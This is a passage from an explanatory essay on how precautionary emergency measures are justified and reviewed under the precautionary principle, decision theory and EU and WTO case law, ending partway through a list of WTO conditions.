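# Precautionary emergency measures: how courts and impact assessments review them, and how political leaders abuse them

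## What a precautionary emergency measure is

A precautionary emergency measure is an urgent restriction that a government imposes to prevent serious harm before anyone has established how great the danger is or whether the restriction will work. In the spring of 2020, for example, governments closed schools and shops to protect people from a virus that doctors had known about for roughly three months. Food regulators do something similar on a smaller scale when they pull a product from the shelves after an early warning, and some proposals would let officials halt advanced AI systems on the same basis. Governments act before they have proof because the harm may occur while they wait for it. However, the restriction is certain to take away some people's liberty or income immediately, when its benefit is still partly uncertain.

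Lawyers draw on two bodies of writing to analyze these measures. One covers emergencies and the special powers that governments claim in them. The other covers the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental law, where the threats were mostly slow. The two are hard to combine, and much of the confusion arises because lawyers in each field use the words "emergency", "risk", "uncertainty" and "precaution" differently.

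### Emergency as a matter of degree

*Proportionality during Times of Crisis*, a paper by the legal scholars Ondřejek and Horák (2024), defines an emergency as a disaster that comes from outside the legal system and meets two criteria. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which means that officials lack information they need to understand the disaster and predict its consequences. The second is seriousness, which means how bad those consequences could be. A constitutional deadlock does not count as an emergency because it arises within the legal system.

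Both criteria, uncertainty and seriousness, come in degrees. A government always knows something about a threat but never everything, and no real threat is wholly harmless or absolutely bad. Ondřejek and Horák therefore treat "emergency" and "normality" as the ends of a scale, with every actual situation somewhere between them, and speak of an emergency when uncertainty and seriousness are clearly higher than usual. A situation can move along the scale while the threat stays the same. For example, as doctors learn how a disease spreads, the situation moves back towards normality even if the disease remains just as deadly, and the government can claim less latitude than it could in the first weeks.

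The two criteria leave out urgency. Bellenghi (2025), in *Neither Normalcy nor Crisis*, compared the emergency laws of EU member states and found four recurring features: exceptionality (the authorities cannot cope with their ordinary tools), seriousness, suddenness and urgency. Only seriousness is also one of the two criteria. Ondřejek and Horák mention time pressure as a reason why governments know so little when they decide, but they leave it out of the definition. A chemical that may damage fertility over several decades therefore scores high on both criteria, because the threat is grave and poorly understood, even though a legislature has years to study it. Bellenghi keeps the word "emergency" for abrupt shocks that demand immediate action, and puts gradual, "slow-burning" threats under the broader notion of crisis. A useful definition of an emergency measure has to require urgency as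 well as the other two conditions.

Bellenghi is also less comfortable with sliding scales and treats whether an emergency exists as an objective question. On this view, the law should set criteria precise enough for judges to review, because loose criteria invite permanent emergencies. This seems partly right, since "manifestly higher than usual" gives judges little guidance. But even the legal texts in Bellenghi's survey use words of degree, such as Slovenia's "a great and general danger", and it is hard to see how a statute could fix in advance exactly how much ignorance makes an emergency.

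### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that we can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind we cannot. A bet on a fair die is a risk because the odds are known, while someone who enters an unmapped jungle faces uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between decisions "under risk" and "under uncertainty". It also gives a technical sense of "risk", in which the risk of an accident is the statistically expected number of deaths.

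The difference matters when officials calculate expected deaths. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, a danger that Sunstein thinks deserves extremely serious attention. The expected toll is one death (100,000 × 1/100,000), which an official can weigh against the cost of prevention. If experts could say only that the chance of those deaths was between one in a million and one in a hundred, the expected toll would range from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths, and an official could use the calculation to defend almost any policy.

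The odds are rarely known outside games of chance. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says that the only clear cases of pure risk, where the odds are known, are textbook ones with dice and coins. People who claim to decide under risk have usually chosen to simplify the problem by treating the odds as known. This may do little harm when a river authority has a century of flood records, but it can badly mislead a health ministry in the first month of a new disease, because a precise-looking number hides the fact that the ministry does not know the odds.

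Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, which research can reduce. The OECD, in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, contrasts it with randomness, which research cannot remove. In an emergency, there is epistemic uncertainty about both the harm and the remedy. Early in the pandemic, for example, nobody knew how much infection a ban on outdoor gatherings would prevent. Uncertainty about the remedy gets less public attention than uncertainty about the threat, though it can be just as great.

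### The precautionary principle

German environmental policy adopted a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly a principle of taking care beforehand, in the 1970s. Most lawyers now quote the version in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992): "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

The sentence applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible, and it covers only cost-effective measures. In those cases, a government may not cite a lack of proof as its reason for waiting. It may still have other reasons to wait, and the wording does not specify which measures it should take if it acts.

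The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. Both arise only after someone has identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it but could not determine how great the risk is. Whether to act is a political judgement about how much risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be legitimate. The possible measures range from funding research or warning the public to a total ban. The Commission wanted the chosen measure to be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures against similar risks, based on an examination of the disadvantages of both acting and not acting, and open to revision as the science develops.

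Public arguments often confuse the decision to act with the decision about which measure to take. A government that shows that a virus might kill a great many people has made a case for doing something, but not yet for closing playgrounds. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with further research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is somewhat stronger, and regulatory controls when it is stronger still. This is good advice for slow threats, but an emergency rules out some of the gentler options because research may finish after the harm has happened.

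Versions of the principle also differ in strength. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. Weak versions permit regulators to address a danger before they fully understand it. The standard example is the Rio wording, which 172 countries adopted by consensus. Under the strong version, some regulation is the default response to any serious threat, and whoever creates the risk must prove that it is acceptable before the restriction is lifted. The usual example of strong precaution is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, issued by a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity but, unlike Sachs's version, does not require the threat to be serious.

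The OECD distinguishes three readings of the precautionary principle. On the minimal reading, uncertainty does not justify inaction. On the median reading, it justifies action, and on the maximal reading, it makes legislation necessary until someone has proved that there is no hazard. Versions of the principle also differ in the remedy they require. In a classification by Richard Stewart that Sunstein reproduces, one version requires only a margin of safety, another the best available technology, and the most severe an outright prohibition. Someone can therefore support acting on weak evidence but only with a mild remedy, or require stronger evidence but support a severe remedy.

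Sunstein regards the weak version as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty, and rejects the strong one as paralysing. He argues that every option, including inaction, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. Banning a drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Sachs replies that strong precaution, sensibly defined, only creates a presumption against a risky activity. The activity's proponent can rebut it, for instance by showing that the benefits outweigh the costs, and the American system for approving new drugs already works along these lines.

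Sachs has the stronger argument when a company wants permission to sell something, because regulators can ask the company for evidence and keep the product off the market in the meantime. His argument fits many emergency measures less well. In a lockdown, the "risk creator" is anyone who leaves the house, and few people can prove that they are not infectious. The lockdown also has its own dangers, so the same reasoning could require the government to prove that the lockdown is safe. The weak version is a sounder basis for such measures because it allows the government to act early and leaves it to defend the action it chose.

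### Neighbouring kinds of measure

Ordinary precautionary regulation deals with the same ignorance, but without the urgency. A ministry that spends four years deciding whether to restrict a food additive as a precaution has time to consult, commission studies and compare options. Cinnirella (2025), in *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, distinguishes risk regulation and crisis management from emergency powers, which apply when the matter is urgent and the existing arrangements prove insufficient. These powers allow temporary, last-resort measures that may depart from the ordinary rules.

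Disaster response begins when the harm is already visible, so evacuating people during a flood needs no precautionary justification. The boundary between precaution and disaster response is blurred in practice and also in EU law, which officially defines a disaster as any situation that "has or may have" a severe impact. Ferri, in *The ‘Antechamber’ of Emergencies* (2025), treats emergency management as a cycle that starts before the event, and finds the precautionary principle most useful in those preliminary phases. On that account, a single flood or epidemic can call for precaution one week and disaster response the next.

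A state of emergency is a legal status that a parliament or government declares, giving the executive exceptional powers for a period. Some legal systems have no such status, so Ondřejek and Horák define an emergency by the facts, regardless of whether anyone has declared one. Emergencies and declarations do not always coincide. A health minister may close a market under an ordinary public health statute while no state of emergency is in force, and a leader who wants to abuse emergency powers may declare one when there is no danger.

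### Three cases

*A lockdown in March 2020* fits the definition well. The possible harm was enormous, the decision could not wait, and officials knew little about how fast the virus spread or what distance between people was safe. Ondřejek and Horák point out that even the European judges who later faulted Switzerland for banning demonstrations accepted that knowledge had been very limited at the start and that states had to act quickly. Although people were already dying, the lockdown was a precaution and not disaster response. Hospitals were treating the existing patients, while the lockdown was meant to prevent further infections, whose number nobody could predict. The same order would fit much less well two years later, when the disease was still serious but scientists understood it far better.

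A pesticide ban is usually ordinary regulation, and of the strong kind. Under European rules, a pesticide needs approval before anyone may sell it, and the authorities treat the substance as hazardous until its maker shows otherwise. The EUR-Lex summary *The precautionary principle* lists pesticides, medicines and food additives as exceptions to the general EU position that consumers have to show a product is dangerous. A refusal at the end of a long scientific review involves no emergency. But if a new study links an approved pesticide to acute poisoning in children, and the regulator suspends sales that week while it checks the result, the urgency makes the suspension a precautionary emergency measure.

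Suppose a developer finds in a safety test that its new AI model gives usable advice on making a pathogen more contagious, and the government orders the company to suspend the model the same day. Nobody has been hurt, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds that a user would succeed. The order's effect is also unclear, since a rival's model may offer the same advice a month later. If the model is already in public use, the order meets every part of the definition. If it has not been released, the need is less urgent, and officials may have time for a second test.

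The dispute in the AI case would be over whether the danger is plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply at all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article that applies the principle to AI, quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which dismissed the fears behind a proposed California safety law as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". Under the Commission's approach, a scenario alone would not be enough, because someone must first have identified a possible harmful effect and evaluated it scientifically. A documented test result is much stronger evidence than a scenario, though how much stronger depends on how well the test predicts what people could do with the model outside the laboratory.

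### Two mistakes and two reviewers

A government that decides under uncertainty may act needlessly, which statisticians call a false positive, or fail to act when it should, a false negative. According to the OECD, false positives can cause financial losses, restrict freedoms and deny people the benefits of a restricted technology, while false negatives can damage health and the environment. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other, at least until better information is available.

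Hansen and Tickner (2013), whose study the OECD cites, examined 88 cases that had been put forward as possible false alarms and concluded that only four, fewer than one in twenty, had led to unnecessary measures. This finding counts against the idea that precaution is mostly panic, but it is weak evidence about emergencies. The OECD presents the figure as anecdotal evidence and adds that frequency may matter less than impact, since a few wrong choices about a major technology can outweigh many small ones. False alarms are also hard to count because the harm is absent after both a false alarm and a successful precaution, so telling them apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the measure.

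Courts and impact assessors both examine government decisions for these kinds of mistakes. Courts normally review a measure *ex post* (after it has taken effect) and ask whether the government, given what it knew, was entitled to restrict people's rights as far as it did. They often use proportionality analysis, which tests whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. Impact assessors normally review a measure *ex ante* (before it takes effect) and ask whether its expected benefits justify its costs, compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing.

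## The argument against requiring evidence before acting

Hardly anyone says as a general rule that a government must have proof before it acts against a grave danger, but people do demand proof in particular cases. Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly one-fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm that waiting for proof can cause. Officials disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a link to lung disease, and by the time scientists established one, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

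The argument against the demand has four steps:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so nobody can put them right afterwards.
2. Evidence about a new danger takes time to gather, or arrives only with the harm itself.
3. Waiting for evidence therefore has a cost, namely the harm that occurs in the meantime.
4. A rule that forbids action before proof will therefore sometimes guarantee the very loss that the action could have prevented.

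This argument defeats an absolute requirement of proof, but it does not show that any particular restriction would do more good than harm. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* describes a more ambitious policy, under which governments restrict activities with uncertain but potentially serious consequences until they have largely resolved the uncertainty. Defending that policy in a given case requires estimating the harm from waiting and the harm from the restriction.

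### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A threat has a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, it will cause a loss of 1,000 units (of money, lives or anything else people value), and 60% of that loss will occur during the month scientists need to find out whether it is real. A restriction for that month causes a loss of 20 units and prevents all of the threat's losses during the month. After the month everyone knows the truth, and the government can deal with the remaining 40% whether or not it acted earlier.

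If a government waits, it has a 5% chance of losing 600 units, an average loss of 30. Restricting causes a loss of 20, so acting is better, even though the threat is not real and the order is unnecessary in 19 cases out of 20. Over twenty such cases, the orders cause losses of 400 units and prevent, on average, one loss of 600. If the chance is 2%, the average loss from waiting is only 12, so acting is worse. The two options are equal when the chance is one in thirty (20/600).

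A standard that requires the danger to be more likely than not would forbid the restriction in both cases, which is right at 2% but wrong at 5%. It would still forbid action at 49%, when waiting loses 294 units on average. Such a standard makes sense when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, as in a dispute over a debt. In the example, wrongly waiting loses 580 units more than acting would have, which is twenty-nine times the 20 units wasted by a needless order.

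Real officials do not know whether the chance is 5% or 2%. If experts could say only that it was between 1% and 10%, the average cost of waiting would be anywhere from 6 to 60, and nobody could tell whether a restriction costing 20 was worthwhile. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) suggests breakeven analysis for such cases. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even though no one can say which figure is likelier. For the invented threat, the method would support the order if every credible estimate of its probability were above one in thirty, and would count against it if every estimate were below. It gives no answer when the estimates fall on both sides, as they often will in the first days of an emergency.

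The answer is just as sensitive to the other inputs. If the restriction prevented only half of the month's loss, its average benefit would fall to 15 and acting would be a mistake. If only 2% of the loss fell within the month, the average loss from waiting would be 1 unit, and the government could easily justify doing the research first. The argument is therefore much stronger for a fast-moving epidemic than for a chemical that does damage over decades.

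### Why hindsight misleads

Suppose the government issues the order when the chance that the threat is real is 5%, and the month passes quietly. If the order fully prevents the harm, the month would have been quiet whether or not the threat was real, so the chance that it was real is still 5%. The quiet month is therefore not evidence for opponents, who will say the order was needless, or for ministers, who will say it worked. If the order had only an even chance of stopping a real threat, a quiet month would be slight evidence against the threat, lowering the chance that it was real to about 2.6%.

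Waiting produces clearer evidence, though people can still misjudge the decision to wait. If the threat is real, there are victims, and an inquiry will examine why nobody acted. If it is not, the government looks level-headed. But if the threat had a 5% chance of being real, the government was lucky, and waiting was still a bad gamble.

Independent research can solve part of this problem. While a factory is closed, a laboratory can test the substance it released to find out whether the closure was necessary. But if the only source of evidence is the harm itself, the restriction prevents anyone from learning whether to lift it. A government could renew such an order indefinitely on the ground that the uncertainty had not changed, and a leader who wants to exaggerate a threat could exploit this. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest when officials can investigate the danger while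 the restriction is in force.

Hindsight also complicates the record of past false alarms. Hansen and Tickner counted four needless precautions out of 88. According to Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, the other 84 included both real risks and cases in which "the jury is still out". Some of the undecided cases may yet prove to have been false alarms.

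The philosopher Christian Munthe, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would judge a decision by whether it was responsible given the information available at the time, even if the outcome was bad. This is fairer than counting needless orders, since 19 needless orders out of 20 would be a good record in the invented example. But officials can exploit this test too, by later claiming they had worse information than they did, so it depends on a record of what they knew when they decided.

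### Whether waiting costs anything

Critics can accept that some harms are irreversible and still object that waiting has benefits. Sunstein points out that research can establish a danger's unknown probability, which is a reason to delay. The version of the American government's guidance on regulatory analysis that applied until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it added that delay has its own costs. Sunstein doubts that agencies can usually weigh those costs against the value of new data, because the comparison requires the information they are waiting for.

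Neither side therefore has a number, so some defenders of precaution rely on history instead. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a systematic pattern of serious errors needs correcting, and he finds such a pattern in past delays. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel attributes this pattern to unequal information and political influence, because powerful parties gain from an activity soon, while the harm is uncertain, distant, or both. Steel also looked at cases that critics call excessive precaution. In many of them the government had not regulated at all, and in others it had taken only mild steps, such as requiring a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

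The history is good evidence that governments have often been too slow to act on environmental and consumer hazards. It is much weaker support for emergency measures, because a warning label is inexpensive and easy to remove, while an order closing every school in a country is expensive and hard to undo. The political pressures may also differ, since a minister facing a sudden, frightening threat may worry more about being blamed for doing too little than about complaints from any industry.

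### The risks that precaution creates

Sunstein argues that strong precaution forbids every option, because restrictions can themselves do harm in two ways. They can deprive people of a benefit, as a ban on a useful drug does, or push people towards a different danger, which Sunstein calls a substitute risk. For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and a very strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that some households switch to private wells that contain more arsenic.

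Sunstein's example closest to an emergency order is the Soviet Union's relocation of 400,000 people after Chernobyl. The fallout was a reason to move them, but relocation also caused psychological and medical harm, which may have included depression and suicides, and he thinks it unclear whether the policy was justified on health grounds. He also says expensive regulation may kill people by making them poorer. He cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million spent and another of a death for every $15 million, but acknowledges that researchers dispute the effect itself.

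Sunstein suggests that people overlook such dangers for psychological reasons. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. They may also focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. These habits are probably stronger in an emergency, when one threat fills the news and the harm from the remedy is scattered among people nobody is counting.

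Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection assumes that any risk calls for precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are typically about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and historical cases suggest that these risks are seldom about equal. The encyclopedia accepts that a sound version must still consider trade-offs, so that a precaution does not raise the overall level of threat.

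The reply rebuts the claim that precaution is incoherent, but Sunstein is right that "be cautious" does not tell officials which option is the cautious one. The OECD reaches much the same view about energy when it asks whether, given what scientists now know about climate change, it is more precautionary to abandon nuclear power or to keep it. The four-step argument still holds because it always counts the burdens of a restriction. In the invented example, the figure of 20 units has to include missed medical appointments, lost wages and the government's own expenses. An official who leaves out the appointments and wages may enter 20 when the true figure is 40, and will then issue an order that does more harm than good.

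### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, nevertheless proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments take special precautions against the worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible. An extreme way to apply the idea is the maximin rule, under which officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst outcome is a loss of 20 from restricting and 600 from waiting, so maximin favours the restriction. It would do so at a probability of 5%, 2% or one in a billion, because the rule takes no account of probability.

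For that reason maximin needs limits. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use it only under four conditions:

- Nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they give up by playing safe.
- The options they reject could end unacceptably.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. In the first, a person either wins $100 or is shot. In the second, the person either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would sensibly take the second gamble, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

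The difficulty is Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they lose by following the rule. Sunstein notes that when safety requires almost no sacrifice, the rule is trivial, because everyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. When safety requires a large sacrifice, the condition fails. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might require people to stay at home day after day, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate very large gains in health and safety. A restriction on a single suspect product might meet the condition, but a national lockdown would not, since people care a great deal about what they would lose.

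Many economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when the odds are truly unknown, because it depends on probabilities that nobody has. But he concedes that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds. They can usually give at least a range, such as a 1% to 5% chance of catastrophe, and when they can, ignoring the probabilities discards useful information.

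Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but listed four conditions under which it is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may then support eliminating them anyway. In the 2024 article, he asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, he sees a good case for allowing it even when nobody knows the odds. If the worst case were mass death and people lost little from the restriction, the same reasoning would support the restriction.

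This is a better guide than maximin or a demand for proof, because officials can often answer both questions roughly before they know any probabilities. It works less well when the restriction is itself a kind of catastrophe. Sunstein admits that it may be hard to say whether a pandemic would cause greater losses than a huge effort to control it.

### Keeping options open

Economists have another reason to act early, which does not depend on worst cases or even on a dislike of risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a decision-maker who is uncertain now, expects to learn more later, and faces at least one irreversible choice should give extra weight to the reversible ones. A government that leaves a rainforest standing, for example, can still log it next year, but one that clears it loses every other use of the forest more or less permanently. The extra weight is called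 option value. Sunstein based his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on it in 2006, and recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

A temporary restriction can be such an option. Suppose the restriction costs 20 units a month. Suppose also that a real threat would do the remaining 40% of its damage over the following eleven months, and that the government can prevent that damage by keeping the restriction for the rest of the year. If there is a 5% chance that the threat is real, the average costs are as follows.

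| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Restrict for the whole year, whatever the research finds | 240 |
| Never restrict | 50 |
| Wait a month, then restrict only if the threat is real | 41 |
| Restrict for a month, then continue only if the threat is real | 31 |

Acting first and then following the evidence does the least harm. An order that officials cannot or will not lift does by far the most, much more than doing nothing. People who argue for emergency action usually assume that officials will follow the evidence, while opponents often fear, with some reason, that the restriction will last a year.

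Option value can also count against a restriction. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time does not run backwards, and suggests that the word may mean either a loss of flexibility or the loss of something distinctive and perhaps unique. Emergency orders can do irreversible harm in both senses. A small firm may close for good after a month without customers. A patient may miss the scan that would have found a treatable cancer. If the police ban a protest on the eve of an election, holding it afterwards cannot have the same effect.

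These losses can change the result. If the one-month order also had a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 200 units, its average loss would rise from 20 to 40 units, and waiting, with an average loss of 30, would be the better choice. When both acting and waiting could cause permanent losses, irreversibility gives no general reason to prefer action, and officials have to compare how large and how likely the losses are.

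### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The arithmetic that supports acting at 5% can seem to support acting at almost any probability if the possible loss is large enough. With a loss of 1,000 units, the hypothetical restriction breaks even at a chance of one in thirty. With a loss of a billion units, it breaks even at one in thirty million. Someone who wants a restriction could then always justify it by predicting a greater loss instead of finding better evidence. Sunstein thinks that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion danger makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. This exception leaves the problem unsolved, since the troublesome cases are those in which somebody predicts a true catastrophe.

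An opponent of the restriction can use the same method, claiming that the forbidden activity has a one-in-thirty-million chance of leading to a cure for most diseases and that the ban would eliminate that chance. Sunstein includes such "miracles" in his list of what a worst-case rule might eliminate. If both sides may invoke any outcome they can imagine, the result of the calculation depends on which side imagines the more extreme one.

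Most defenders of precaution therefore require some evidence that the threat is plausible. Gardiner requires it to be "realistic". David Resnik, another philosopher discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants scientific arguments for the hypothesis that the threat exists, such as its coherence or its analogy with known cases. Garnett and Parsons describe a similar proposal for an "epistemic threshold", a minimum of evidence below which claims about a risk are untenable. These requirements partly concede the point to people who demand evidence, because officials who act before they have proof must still have some reason to believe in the danger.

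Requiring a minimum of plausibility excludes threats that someone has made up. It does less to guard against threats that have respectable science behind them but a minute probability, because, as Resnik says, a threat can be plausible even when people think it almost certainly won't happen. For such threats, it is sensible to limit what the government may spend or restrict based on the calculation alone. A week's pause for an inspection might be reasonable on such evidence, but a year's closure would need much more.

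## How much evidence of danger the law requires

Legislators and judges have mostly looked for a middle course between requiring proof of danger, which would sometimes make governments act too late, and accepting any fear, which would let them restrict almost anything. They set an evidence threshold, the least evidence of danger that the law accepts as a ground for acting. They rarely express it as a probability. Statutes use phrases such as "possibility of harmful effects" or "grave danger", and judges decide case by case what those phrases require.

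The threshold determines only whether a government may act at all. A measure that meets it can still fail because it restricts people's rights too much.

### European Union law

Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, allows provisional measures against a suspected danger to health under these conditions:

- Officials have assessed the available information.
- The assessment has identified a possibility of harmful effects on health.
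- Scientific uncertainty persists.
- The measure is necessary for the level of health protection that the EU has chosen, and restricts trade no more than that protection requires.
- Officials review the measure within a reasonable time, which depends on the danger and on the kind of information they still need.

The first three conditions set a fairly low evidence threshold. Officials must have looked at the evidence and found a possible harm, but they need not show that the harm is likely. According to Ferri, a judgment about British beef profoundly influenced the regulation.

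British vets first detected bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. On 20 March 1996, a committee of scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, in people under 42. The committee called a link to BSE the most likely explanation, though it had no direct evidence of one. Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove transmission to humans, and recommended stricter handling of carcasses and animal feed. On 27 March the European Commission went much further and temporarily banned Britain from exporting cattle, beef and products derived from them to any country.

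In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice of the European Communities upheld the ban. Britain had argued that the disease was ten years old, that controls were already in place, and that any remaining risk to people was negligible. The court found that the committee's statement had turned the link from a theoretical hypothesis into a possibility, and that the EU did not have to wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The judges also had evidence that the existing controls were failing, since inspectors had found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. The Commission's case was stronger because the ban was temporary and the Commission had promised an inspection, further research and a review.

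The Court of Justice of the European Communities required much less evidence of danger from individual products. Britain pointed out that the veterinary committee had found no risk of transmission through bull semen. The court replied that when the Commission acted, nobody had definitively ruled out transmission from parent to calf. That comes close to requiring proof of safety. Once officials had shown that BSE might endanger people, they needed hardly any evidence about a particular export. This standard is defensible for a few weeks while experts check each product, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban. The Commission lifted the ban on semen after the committee gave a new opinion.

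Later research confirmed that BSE can infect people. The judges rightly did not rely on hindsight, and the ban would have been just as lawful if the research had shown that British beef was safe.

### The bar on purely hypothetical risk

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, explained what evidence of danger is too weak to justify a precautionary measure. Farmers were adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines ineffective. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban, and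 the president of the Court of First Instance refused to suspend it during the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Press Release No 48/99*, 1999).

Nobody had proved that resistance was passing from livestock to people in this way. The World Health Organization and other bodies had still advised ending the practice, according to the court's press release, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002). The EU's own committee on animal nutrition disagreed with the ban, having concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had asked for action. The court upheld the ban and accepted that the Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave scientific reasons of comparable authority.

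In its judgment, the court said that officials do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be, but they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in the commentary *Precautionary Principle*). Conjecture is not enough because no scientist can prove that a substance will never harm anyone. If a bare possibility of harm were enough, a government could ban any product it disliked.

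A risk assessment is supposed to separate evidence from conjecture, but a good one takes time, which is a problem in an emergency. The judges in *Pfizer* asked for as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allow, but said that officials who don't have time to finish one may still act if the measure appears essential. Ferri reports that in two related cases the court applied the precautionary principle even though the EU institution had done no risk assessment beforehand. Some scholars conclude that the principle could always apply, since experts can nearly always find something to disagree about. This seems slightly overstated, because the EU's courts have rejected several national bans for lack of evidence, but it is a fair warning about how little evidence the law may require when officials say a matter is urgent.

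### Who has to produce the evidence

The challengers in *Blaise* thought the EU's pesticide regulation was too weak. In September 2016, Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people went into shops in the French department of Ariège and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. When prosecutors charged them, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. The French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the regulation complied with that principle. In *Case C-616/17* (2019), the Court of Justice found nothing that affected the regulation's validity.

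As in the European Commission's guidance, someone has to identify and evaluate a possible harm before officials act. The judges required a comprehensive evaluation using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the studies are inconclusive, a restriction is justified when real harm remains likely "should the risk materialise". This means that harm must be likely if the danger is real, but it sets no minimum for the chance that the danger is real. In the invented example of a month-long restriction, the wording would therefore not distinguish a 5% threat, which justified the order, from a 2% threat, which did not. The test excludes claims with poor scientific support but leaves officials to decide how small a chance is worth acting on.

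A pesticide cannot be approved until its maker proves that it is safe, so the government does not need to establish a danger to keep it off the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that the authorities must also consider independent research that contradicts the company's own studies.

The law can require stronger evidence of danger once a product has been approved. *Fidenato* (2017) concerned an Italian ban on growing a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. The emergency clause for such products applies only when it is "evident" that they are likely to constitute a serious risk, and the Court of Justice held that the precautionary principle could not replace this condition. Ferri attributes the ruling to the clause's unusually precise wording. The stricter test is also sensible because experts had already examined the maize, so a government that wanted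 to stop it needed stronger grounds than the uncertainty they had already considered.

### How consistent the European thresholds are

Garnett and Parsons looked for a pattern in 15 EU laws and rulings: eight pieces of legislation, three Council or Commission decisions, and four judgments. They rated each as a weak, moderate or strong application of the precautionary principle. Weak applications required firm evidence of harm, while strong ones required little evidence or made the producer prove safety.

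The legislation was very inconsistent. Three laws were strong applications of precaution, three moderate and two weak, and the researchers often could not tell what level of uncertainty had justified precaution. The seven decisions and judgments were more uniform, partly because judges follow earlier cases. Five were weak applications, including a Court of Justice ruling against a Dutch policy of prohibiting foods with added vitamins unless the population had a nutritional need for them. The other two were a Dutch restriction on the wood preservative creosote, rated weak to moderate, and the British beef ban, rated moderate to strong.

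Garnett and Parsons concluded that officials and judges tended to require less evidence when the threat to human health was severe. The ratings fit that conclusion, since the possible harm was moderate or low in all five cases rated weak, while BSE threatened to kill people. But the study is thin evidence about emergencies, because only one of the seven rulings concerned a sudden threat to life. The sample is also not representative, because the researchers chose cases they thought would be informative. Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer with an interest in the subject, funded the research.

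### World trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) normally requires them to base the restriction on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body divided it into four conditions, all of which a government must meet:

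1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
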